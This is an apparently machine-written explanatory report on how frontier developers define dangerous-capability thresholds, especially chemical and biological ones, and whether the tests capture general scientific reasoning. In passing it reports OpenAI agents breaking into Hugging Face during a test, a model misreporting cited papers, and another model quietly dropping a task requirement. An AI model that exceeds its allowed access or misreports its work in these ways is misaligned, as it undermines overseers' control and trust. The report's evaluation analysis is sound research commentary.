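# Dangerous-Capability Categories and General Reasoning Ability in Frontier Model Evaluation

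## What are dangerous-capability categories, and what is general reasoning ability?

A dangerous-capability category is an area of possible severe harm, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, in which an AI developer tests its models. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, use these categories to decide how much protection a new model needs before employees or customers may use it. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each publish a document that lists their categories and describes what the company will do when a model becomes too capable in one of them.

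General reasoning ability is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields, to the extent that it can be separated from knowledge of any one field. General scientific reasoning is this ability applied to research: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, analysing data and changing approach when the results are poor. None of the three companies has a category for it. But a model that improves at it will probably also improve at designing vaccines, repairing software and several of the dangerous capabilities that the categories are meant to detect.

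The approach goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), which proposed that developers test both whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it is inclined to use them. Its list of capabilities included cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and AI development. It also included long-horizon planning, which is hardly a field of harm and has only a minor place in the companies' current lists. Anthropic published its first frontier safety policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve developers with such policies.

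### The parts of a category

Every category rests on a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and what currently stops them. The developer uses that account to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which stronger protections are required. It then tests whether a new model has reached the threshold, and adds the protections if the model has or may have. Anthropic calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain thing, then the company must guard it more strictly against misuse and theft.

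The wording of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons specifies much of the threat model behind each. The thresholds, which Anthropic elsewhere abbreviates as CB-1 and CB-2, appear in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, 2026. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Because the weapons are already known, the main obstacle in this threat model is that such people do not know how to complete the work.

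CB-2 concerns novel weapons and a more capable adversary. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team that could use the model to take a new agent from design through testing and formulation to release, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and "a small number" means something like hundreds. The possible harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and "otherwise" refers to a world in which the team has access only to the best AI models of 2023.

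Without the fixed point of comparison in that last footnote, a developer could compare each new model with the one before it, and no single release would ever seem to add much. Anthropic rewrote the CB-2 threshold in May 2026 to match the threat model more closely.

The protections for CB-1 include classifiers that screen conversations in real time, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the screening, and security controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For CB-2, Anthropic promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider set of uses. For the industry as a whole, it recommends stronger protections, which should make even well-staffed attackers unlikely to steal a model or reliably get past its restrictions. Since February 2026, the company has separated its recommendations for the industry from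 what it commits to do alone, because it thinks the world might be less safe if one developer paused while others continued.

### How developers test against a threshold

No single test determines whether a model has reached a threshold. In 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, reasoning that predefined tests might miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report released with the model in July 2026, lists the evidence the company uses: automated tests, uplift trials, attempts by outside experts to extract dangerous help, and third-party assessments.

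Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the other resources they have, such as a search engine, textbooks and colleagues. An uplift trial measures this directly by comparing how well one group does a task with the model and how well a comparable group does it without. These trials take a lot of effort, and Anthropic may leave them out for a model that does not advance the frontier. Automated tests take less effort, but they score only the model, so someone still has to infer from the score how much a person would gain.

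A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. A model may fail a problem when it has to answer at once but solve it when it can write out its reasoning first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Testers can also draw many answers and keep the best one, which is called best-of-N. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques like these, although it thought the risk that it had substantially underrated its models was low. The policy it adopted that month called on testers to match the effort they would expect from an adversary. Weak elicitation tends to make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

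Refusals can mislead in the same way. A finished model turns down many dangerous requests, but a refusal does not show whether the model could have complied. Developers therefore also keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards to test what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own. The finished model refused, so the only evidence about capability comes from the helpful-only version, which remained well below the level of ability such a campaign needs. Anthropic's default in the same document is to test the finished model with its safeguards on, so readers have to check which version each score belongs to.

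Anthropic's decisions about Opus 5 show how far a final judgement can depart from the tests in a category. Anthropic conceded that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model has passed the CB-1 threshold. It treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones that it had already treated that way as a precaution. It did not treat Opus 5 as having CB-2 capabilities, although the model matched or slightly beat a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, on some automated tests. Anthropic based that decision on further evidence indicating that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this field.

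### The lists in 2026

The three companies agree on chemical and biological weapons and on AI systems that speed up AI research. They agree on less beyond that.

| Developer | Latest published framework | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1); novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2); misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated research and development in key domains |
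| OpenAI | *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, April 15, 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research and misalignment, now one domain |

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most plainly on cyberattack. Anthropic tests for it at length and reports the results in its system cards, but its July 2026 policy has no cyber threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes it one of three "Tracked Categories", each with a High and a Critical threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time of the revision, summarizes what each level triggers. High ability in biology or chemistry calls for security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, safeguards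 against misuse. High ability in cyber also calls for safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI had not yet specified a response for the Critical level.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, reports that Astra was the first model the company placed at the Critical level in cyber. It explains that a model at this level, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without anyone guiding each step.

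Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a third-party summary of the September 2025 version, lists three misuse domains (weapons, cyberattack and manipulation) and two others, machine-learning research and misalignment. The current text, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the same purpose, and the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that it merges machine-learning research and misalignment into one domain. Google DeepMind (2025), in a post updated in April 2026, also announced the Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of level for certain domains.

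### How a risk gets onto a list

OpenAI has been the most explicit about its reasons for including a risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists the five criteria that a capability must meet under the 2025 revision: the danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI studies some other capabilities as "Research Categories", without holding them to the same thresholds. One of these is long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

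The same revision removed persuasion, one of the four categories in the December 2023 framework, and left it to OpenAI's ordinary usage rules. The other three categories were cybersecurity, autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk. Fortune (2025) found safety experts split over the revision as a whole, with some welcoming its clearer categories.

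Persuasion might fail the test because its harm would probably build up over many conversations and elections, which fits badly with "immediate or irreversible", and because that harm is hard to measure in a laboratory. But five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it defined as the ability to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations. Since two well-informed companies made opposite decisions about much the same capability in the same year, a category's absence from a list is weak evidence that the capability is harmless.

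General reasoning ability would not meet OpenAI's criteria either, though for a different reason. Developers regularly measure something like it, but it has no specific harm attached. Nobody can judge whether the harm from "solves unfamiliar problems" is severe or irreversible until someone specifies the problems, and then the judgement is about a domain such as biology or cyberattack. Because a category is defined by a particular harm, general reasoning ability would be excluded however powerful it became.

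OpenAI's list may be due for a change. In July 2026, during a test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI concluded in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework two weeks later.

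OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28) announced work on a framework for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about the risk of going ahead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes stricter isolation, monitoring and safety reviews at each stage from training to release. OpenAI does not appear to have released version 3 of the Preparedness Framework by then. The changes so far concern how OpenAI contains and monitors its models, and do not seem to have affected the categories. In September, Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* still listed chemistry, biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement as the fields for outside evaluation.

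### Facts, skills, reasoning and long work

Even a well-chosen category doesn't settle which abilities make up a high score. In a harmless example, a plant makes methanol from carbon dioxide and hydrogen over a catalyst of copper and zinc oxide. The catalyst loses half its activity in a few months, so the owners ask a chemist who has never worked with it to make it last longer.

She needs to know some facts, such as that sulphur poisons copper, and that hot, wet gas makes the tiny copper particles clump together, which leaves less of the metal exposed to the gas. She also needs skills learned by repetition, such as running a small test reactor or measuring the surface area of a powder. Even with these facts and skills, she might not know what is wrong at this particular plant.

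To find out, she has to reason. A poison in the incoming gas should damage the catalyst near the inlet first. The reaction produces water, so moisture damage should be worse towards the outlet. A sample from each end of the reactor would therefore help her tell the two explanations apart, and she can work that out without having seen anyone do it. She then has to work with tools for months. She has to order materials, run dozens of trials, keep accurate records, notice in the fifth week that a flow meter has drifted, and throw away the results that depended on it. Many people who would think of taking the two samples would not finish the project.

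These four abilities can partly substitute for one another. A mediocre reasoner with a good troubleshooting manual might do as well as our chemist on a fault the manual covers, and if the chemist had forgotten the effect of sulphur, she could look it up in a few minutes. Reasoning is hardest to replace on faults the manual doesn't cover. The boundaries between the abilities are also less clear than the example suggests, because a problem that takes one person careful thought may be routine for someone who has seen it fifty times.

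When one model outscores another on a biology test, the reason may be more biology in its training, more practice with that kind of question, better reasoning, or more reliable use of tools over long tasks. The score alone doesn't separate these. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about failing catalysts from memory or by reasoning from what it knows about metals, and it gets the same mark either way. In a long task, it may form the right hypothesis and then fail because it overwrote a data file.

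The thresholds also combine these abilities. OpenAI's description of Critical cyber ability includes finding unknown flaws, which takes more than stored facts, and working without a person guiding each step. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with little training, so a model could get a long way towards it with facts and practical instruction. Recalled facts are less useful for CB-2, which concerns agents that do not exist yet.

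It matters which ability is responsible because a developer can respond differently to each. The developer can at least try to keep dangerous facts out of the training data, but trying to keep out the ability that led the chemist to her two samples would also spoil the model for the methanol plant.

### The two disputes

People who accept all these definitions can still disagree about whether the categories miss general ability. A defender of the current system can argue that reasoning causes harm only when applied in a particular field, so good tests in the dangerous fields will detect it wherever it matters. A critic can reply that developers test only the fields someone thought to list, and only as well as the tests allow, while better reasoning improves performance in every field at once. Some laws and proposals already use measures that don't depend on the categories. Certain laws impose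 duties based on the computing power used in training, and OpenAI's leaders have suggested shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company regards perplexity as its closest approximation of a model's IQ.

The other dispute is about whether removing a category's content from a model makes the model safe. If the danger lies mainly in stored facts, a developer who has removed them can make an inability argument, the claim that the model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing even if someone tries to make it. That argument is much weaker if a model that reasons well can work out the missing facts, or use them when a user supplies the documents. How much weaker depends on how well current methods remove knowledge and how much a capable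 model can reconstruct.

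## Do the biology and chemistry tests measure scientific reasoning?

Some of the biology and chemistry tests measure scientific reasoning, but only on short, well-defined problems. The older tests mostly cover facts and laboratory know-how already written down. In newer ones, a model has to find a pattern in data it has never seen, which is closer to what a scientist might do in an afternoon. No automated test in the published reports covers the months of choosing, failing and changing course that make up a research project. This gap matters because Anthropic places its strongest models below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, mainly because they are still weak at that kind of work.

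### Facts and written know-how

The best-known early test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Li and colleagues published its 3,668 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in 2024. They left out the most sensitive information and asked about closely related material, assuming that a model that does well on these questions can probably supply the sensitive information too. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter right. GPT-4 already answered roughly four-fifths of the biology questions correctly.

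Some WMDP questions call for a calculation or a short inference, but good recall is probably enough for most. At the methanol plant, a recall question would be about what sulphur does to copper, not where in the reactor to take a sample. Researchers now use WMDP mainly to check whether unlearning has removed knowledge from a model, and developers rely on harder tests to judge danger.

Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Anthropic credits the test to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions with images about problems that come up in practical laboratory work. In a harmless example of the same style, a test-taker might see a photograph of cells that have stopped growing and have to choose which of several explanations fit. Test-takers must pick every correct statement and no wrong one, so a partly correct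 answer scores nothing. This strict scoring partly explains why expert virologists averaged only 0.221, even though they had the internet and answered questions in their own specialisms.

VCT measures the part of a laboratory skill that people can put into words. It may also measure some reasoning, since a model has to connect a symptom with a cause. But a problem that puzzles a newcomer may be familiar to a model trained on thousands of accounts of failed experiments, and the score doesn't show whether the model worked out the answer or recognised it. *GPT Rosalind 5.5*, an OpenAI safety report, separates these abilities, at least in name, by listing closed-ended knowledge, troubleshooting that relies on tacit knowledge, protein design and DNA design as the subjects of different tests.

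In July 2026, Anthropic reported a VCT score of 0.59 for Opus 5, against 0.56 for Mythos 5, 0.47 for Opus 4.8 and 0.45 for Sonnet 5. In September, Anthropic updated its version of the test so that newer models could use their thinking and effort settings, and Mythos 5 then scored higher than Opus 5. The table gives both sets of scores and the results from two longer virology tasks.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 | Level Anthropic considers notable |
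|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, earlier version | 0.56 | 0.59 | not reported | 0.221 (expert average) |
| VCT, updated version | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.221 (expert average) |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.77 | 0.802 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | 0.872 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |

Anthropic does not think the changes between the two versions of VCT reflect real differences in CB-1 capability, and that seems right. A gap of three or four points that changes sign with the test settings doesn't show which model is better. Another reason to ignore small gaps is that Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 5 (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and reported the highest score on each test. The gap between the models and the experts is much larger and appears in both versions.

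Anthropic built the two longer tasks with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science. The model plans a complex virology project from start to finish and earns points on a rubric for the steps it includes. This takes more than recall, because the model has to order many steps and keep them consistent with one another. But the plan concerns known biology, so a model that knows the literature and plans thoroughly can do well without discovering anything.

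Thoroughness alone can change a model's score. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task, below two earlier models, Mythos Preview (0.81) and Opus 4.7 (0.82). In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the same model with more safeguards for general use), Anthropic (2026) attributed the lower score to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards. Anthropic did not believe that the model had become less capable.

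SecureBio found a similar divide between short questions and longer work when it assessed a pre-release model in April 2026. The model outscored every human expert on tests of expert-level knowledge. SecureBio called the model's results on tasks that required tools, including a protein-design workflow, strong but less conclusive.

### From test scores to the laboratory bench

If a high score on such tests meant that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, beginners who used the model should do better in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to work either with mid-2025 language models or with the internet only. Both groups attempted the same series of virology procedures by hand.

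About 5.2% of the model group (four people) and 6.6% of the internet group (five people) completed the core series. By then, OpenAI's o3 had scored 0.438 on VCT, about twice the expert average. Anyone who had seen only that score would probably have expected the model group to do much better.

The trial does not rule out some benefit. The model group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that access to a model multiplied the rate of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate disadvantage to more than a doubling of the success rate. Because hardly anyone in either group finished the whole series, the trial had little power to detect a difference in completion.

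The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models transformed what novices could do in the laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about 2026 models, for which nobody seems to have published a comparable trial. It is also more relevant to CB-1 than to CB-2. A novice may fail because of clumsy pipetting or a contaminated dish, and better reasoning in a model can give only limited help with either. The well-resourced team in the CB-2 threat model already has trained people and a laboratory, so it would want the model for design and judgement.

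### The design tasks

For CB-2, Anthropic uses two automated tasks that it set up with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In one, the model receives RNA sequences, each with a number from a laboratory measurement, without being told what was measured or where the sequences came from. It has to predict the numbers for a second set of sequences, and then propose new sequences that should score as high as possible.

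The prediction score is a Spearman correlation, which compares the model's ranking of the sequences with the true ranking. For n sequences without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a sequence's predicted and true ranks. A model that ranks five sequences correctly except for swapping the best two gets 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Swapping the worst two instead gives the same score, although someone designing a molecule cares mainly about the best. Anthropic now also reports the correlation for the top 5% of sequences, which it found better at separating recent models. The design score is the true measurement for the best new sequence.

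Since 2018, Dyno had given the task to 57 people, whom Anthropic describes as coming from the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Each person had two to three hours. Each model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), and made eight attempts. On average, Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of the human participants in both prediction and design. One of its eight attempts also beat the best human at predicting the properties of the top sequences.

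Dyno has not published the sequences, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and biological facts are of limited use when the model doesn't know what the numbers mean. The RNA task therefore comes much closer to measuring reasoning than VCT does. But it also rewards skill at data analysis. Someone who knew little biology but had spent years fitting models to messy data might do well, and so might a language model that had improved mainly at programming. Although the task is in the biology category, many of the skills it measures would be just as useful for forecasting electricity demand.

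The second task concerns adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which do not cause disease and which doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of an AAV's outer shell, and the model has to estimate the probability that each variant will assemble properly. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

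In some versions of this task, the model also receives public data from a different type of AAV, which can mislead it. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse with these data than without them, while Mythos 5 did about as well either way. Opus 5 diagnosed the problem in much the same way as Mythos 5, but corrected for it more consistently and scored higher.

This may be the closest thing to a test of scientific judgement in Anthropic's automated set. The model has to notice that some of its evidence doesn't apply and act on that, much as the chemist at the methanol plant had to throw out the results that depended on a faulty flow meter. But the model still works for at most 24 hours on a question someone else chose, and it gets a single clear score at the end.

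### What a pass can show

Anthropic calls both Dyno tasks "necessary but insufficient" early indicators, the RNA task for designing novel biological sequences and the AAV task for predicting the properties of new viral shells. If that description is right, a model that scores low is unlikely to be able to run a whole design campaign, but a high score doesn't show that a model can, because it may still fail at everything else a campaign involves. The leading models now do well on these tasks, so the tasks are mostly no longer useful for ruling out danger.

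The tests may also understate what models can do. The anonymous commentary *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* compares the cost of the RNA task for people and for models. One million tokens cost about $50, while the reviewers estimate that a suitable scientist would be paid $150 to $250 an hour. They estimate that the humans had two to ten times the models' resources, and suggest that a larger budget might raise the models' scores.

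Anthropic also ran a version with a larger budget, in which each model got 24 hours, two million tokens and eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview. Most models improved on nearly every measure, and Mythos 5.1 improved on all of them. This gives the reviewers' worry some support, but the models got the larger budget and the graded reports together, so the result doesn't show how much the budget contributed. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure in this version. Anthropic took that as a sign that Opus 5 is weaker at long scientific work that depends on learning from earlier results.

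In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also concedes that its automated tests cover bounded problems, so they could miss the added danger when a model gets better in general and biologists get more research done with it. Anthropic repeated the point for Mythos 5.1 in September. This is very close to the critic's argument that the categories miss general reasoning ability. For example, if a new model read papers faster, wrote better analysis code and caught more of its own mistakes, a research team might get twice as much done with it, while the model's score on a two-hour design task hardly changed.

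The tests can also overstate how much an ordinary user gains from a model today. In June, Anthropic gave two reasons for discounting impressive scores. AI systems tend to do worse in real work than on well-specified tasks, an effect the company knows best from software engineering. And getting the most out of a model in science still takes an expert in the field, an expert in language models and, often, several rounds of trial and error. Yet the same test may miss a general improvement that helps an expert team with all of its work. Without better evidence, it is hard to say which error is larger.

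### How Anthropic ruled out CB-2 for Opus 5

Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk on Opus 5, and all five were in biology. It held no sessions with outside experts and ran no uplift trials, because it judged that the model did not advance beyond Mythos 5. It also did no dedicated expert testing for chemical weapons.

Anthropic had no reason to call Opus 5 the weaker model based on those scores alone, so for its ruling it relied heavily on how the two models did on a more open-ended task.

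Each model had to plan and run a protein-design campaign by itself, with 24 hours and a budget of $10,000. The goal was to produce 30 small proteins that bind to GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle growth, but not to GDF-11, which is nearly identical. Mythos 5 ran the campaign once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early snapshot of Opus 5 ran it twice, at two different effort settings. One run delivered 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid GDF-11. The other delivered no designs and produced no output for its final eight hours.

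Three runs are weak statistical evidence. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, that run would be Mythos 5's a third of the time by chance. Two failures also don't prove that Opus 5 usually fails. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about once in twenty tries, which is roughly the usual cutoff for ruling out a success rate. The two Opus 5 runs also used different settings and an early version of the model, so they are neither exact repeats of each other nor a test of the version Anthropic released.

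The evidence is stronger than these numbers alone, because Anthropic could see how both runs went wrong. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work when it should have been producing designs. Anthropic saw the same problem in other tasks, where the model spent hours repairing an elaborate checking procedure before it had any results to check. This pattern is more credible evidence of a weakness than two isolated failures would be, so it is reasonable to conclude that Opus 5, at least in its early form, was worse than Mythos 5 at managing a long project alone.

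But CB-2 depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, so the model doesn't have to work alone. The failures in the campaign look like failures of self-management, which people can partly correct. A team that noticed Opus 5 checking its work for a third hour could tell it to stop, or write software that limits the time it spends on checks. The campaign provides little evidence about whether Opus 5 could give such a team the insight of a rare specialist.

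Anthropic's argument that Opus 5 falls below the CB-2 threshold relies mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5. Anthropic had already concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, and it judged Opus 5 to be weaker overall. The conclusion about Opus 5 can't be much more certain than the one about Mythos 5.

### The judgement on Mythos 5 and its successor

Anthropic called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models and placed the model near the CB-2 threshold. It thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced team of experts and materially increase their chances of success. That still fell short of CB-2 because the threshold requires a model to replace scarce expertise, and a model can make experts considerably more dangerous without doing so.

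The strongest piece of evidence for crossing the threshold came from people working with the model. Six PhD biologists, each paired with someone skilled in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against a hypothetical engineered plant disease. Three teams had a plant disease specialist and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

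This exercise measures scientific reasoning better than any of the automated tests, because the teams had to form a strategy, weigh alternatives and defend the result. But it can't separate the model's reasoning from its users' reasoning, and no team worked without the model. It was also small, with six teams. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, the specialist teams came out slightly ahead, although the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of the nine participants rated the task impossible without the model. Because both exercises were small and their results differed so much, they give only a rough idea of how far a model can substitute for expertise.

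Nobody had tested the designs in a laboratory, either, and Anthropic acknowledged in June that it could not check whether the biological designs from its pre-launch evaluations would work. It has since obtained some laboratory evidence from harmless research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 used open-source design tools to make protein binders of the sort that drug developers need. Two outside organisations tested the binders, and Anthropic reports that the model could design ones that bind very tightly to their targets. The result depended partly on the specialised tools. A good design is also only the first step in developing a drug, and Anthropic's account doesn't show that the model could plan the rest.

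In chemistry, the published evidence comes almost entirely from human judgement. For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet, and found significant uplift. Its chemistry testers also saw the model make arithmetic errors and state made-up quantities as confidently as ones it had looked up. Three chemistry experts then rated Mythos 5.1. Two thought its help was comparable to that of a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Because there were so few raters and they disagreed so widely, the ratings are little evidence of how well the model reasons in chemistry.

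The September decision to keep Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 was based on four weaknesses. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to return to the same design however they prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem and gave over-optimistic plans until someone challenged it. It sometimes misreported the findings of papers it cited correctly. Its laboratory plans had the wrong level of detail or did not account for limits on space and staff.

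These are mostly faults in general scientific reasoning that would matter just as much in cancer research or materials science, and teaching the model more virology would not fix any of them. A developer could therefore bring a model closer to CB-2 by improving its planning and judgement for ordinary science, without adding any dangerous biology to its training. The Dyno tasks might detect part of that change, such as better handling of misleading data, but they would probably miss an improvement in choosing which problem to work on.

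The outside reviewers agree that Mythos 5.1 probably falls below CB-2, but are uneasy about how Anthropic reached that view. They say the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. They also know of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic has introduced since May 28, 2026, and found no sign that it had asked anyone outside the company to assess the chemical and biological evidence. They want more experts, new automated tests aimed at the main obstacles to making a weapon, and independent assessments, because expert exercises take time and developers may have less time before each release.

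## Do scores on dangerous-capability tests rise with general ability?

Among the models that researchers have compared, those that score higher on ordinary tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge usually also score higher on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. WMDP scores correlate with the general ability that the ordinary tests measure about as strongly as the ordinary tests' own scores do. But the comparison covers only existing models, and developers train most models in broadly similar ways. It doesn't settle whether better reasoning makes a model more dangerous, or what happens when a developer deliberately limits a model's ability in one field.

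### From a table of scores to a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests. To extract one, a researcher starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test. Since the tests use different scales, the researcher subtracts each column's average from its scores and divides by its standard deviation. A score of 1 then means one standard deviation better than the average model in the table.

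The next step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, all these correlations are positive. The psychologist Charles Spearman found this pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed general intelligence as the explanation.

Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across models. This sum is the first component, and a model's value on it serves as its general score. The share of the total variance that the component captures depends on how closely the tests correlate. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. With ten tests, the share is 73% if every correlation is 0.7 and 10% if the tests are uncorrelated. A large share therefore mostly reflects the correlation between tests, and adds little about why they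 correlate.

Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each score as partly the result of shared factors and partly specific to the test. It can estimate several correlated factors, but the researcher has to decide how many to keep. One common approach, parallel analysis, keeps only factors larger than those found in random data with the same number of rows and columns.

### One factor or three

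An early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors rather than one. It interpreted them as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (predicting the next piece of text), which accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. With so few models, the three-factor description fitted the data rather poorly, although a second method better suited to small samples gave similar results.

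The three factors were correlated (reasoning and comprehension at 0.51, for example), and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. By the formula above, a first component would have captured at least 58% of the variance in the same table. So whether a study reports one large factor or three related ones depends partly on the method, and both descriptions can be true.

Later studies mostly report a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one that explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explains 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests, and cites an earlier analysis of 591 models that put the figure at about 66%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between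 model rankings on different tests. The correlation is only slightly lower for tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, than for tests from the same field.

| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three correlated factors: 33%, 31% and 17% of variance |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
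| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component: 90% |

A researcher can raise or lower these percentages by choosing different tests, so they can't be used to rank the studies by how strongly they support a general ability. Scores on five popular tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, for example, will probably correlate more strongly than scores on 27 tasks that range from summarising news to detecting toxic comments.

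### WMDP behaves like another general test

None of this involves a dangerous capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many AI safety tests mainly measure general ability, which would let a developer present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. While investigating this in *Safetywashing*, they also connected general ability to dangerous capabilities.

They used twelve general tests, including grade-school and competition mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense puzzles. The first component captured 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models, which are text predictors that have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They then used Spearman correlation, as Anthropic does for its RNA task, to compare the chat models' ranking on this component with their ranking on each safety test.

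For WMDP, the correlations with general ability were −0.875 in biology, −0.811 in chemistry and −0.860 in cybersecurity. They are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores so that a higher number meant a safer model. Models with more general ability tended to answer more of the weapons-related questions correctly.

The twelve general tests typically have a correlation of about 0.84 with their shared component, which explains 70.8% of their variance (0.84 is the square root of 0.708). The correlations for the three WMDP subjects fall on either side of that figure, so in this sample they follow the component about as closely as a typical general test does.

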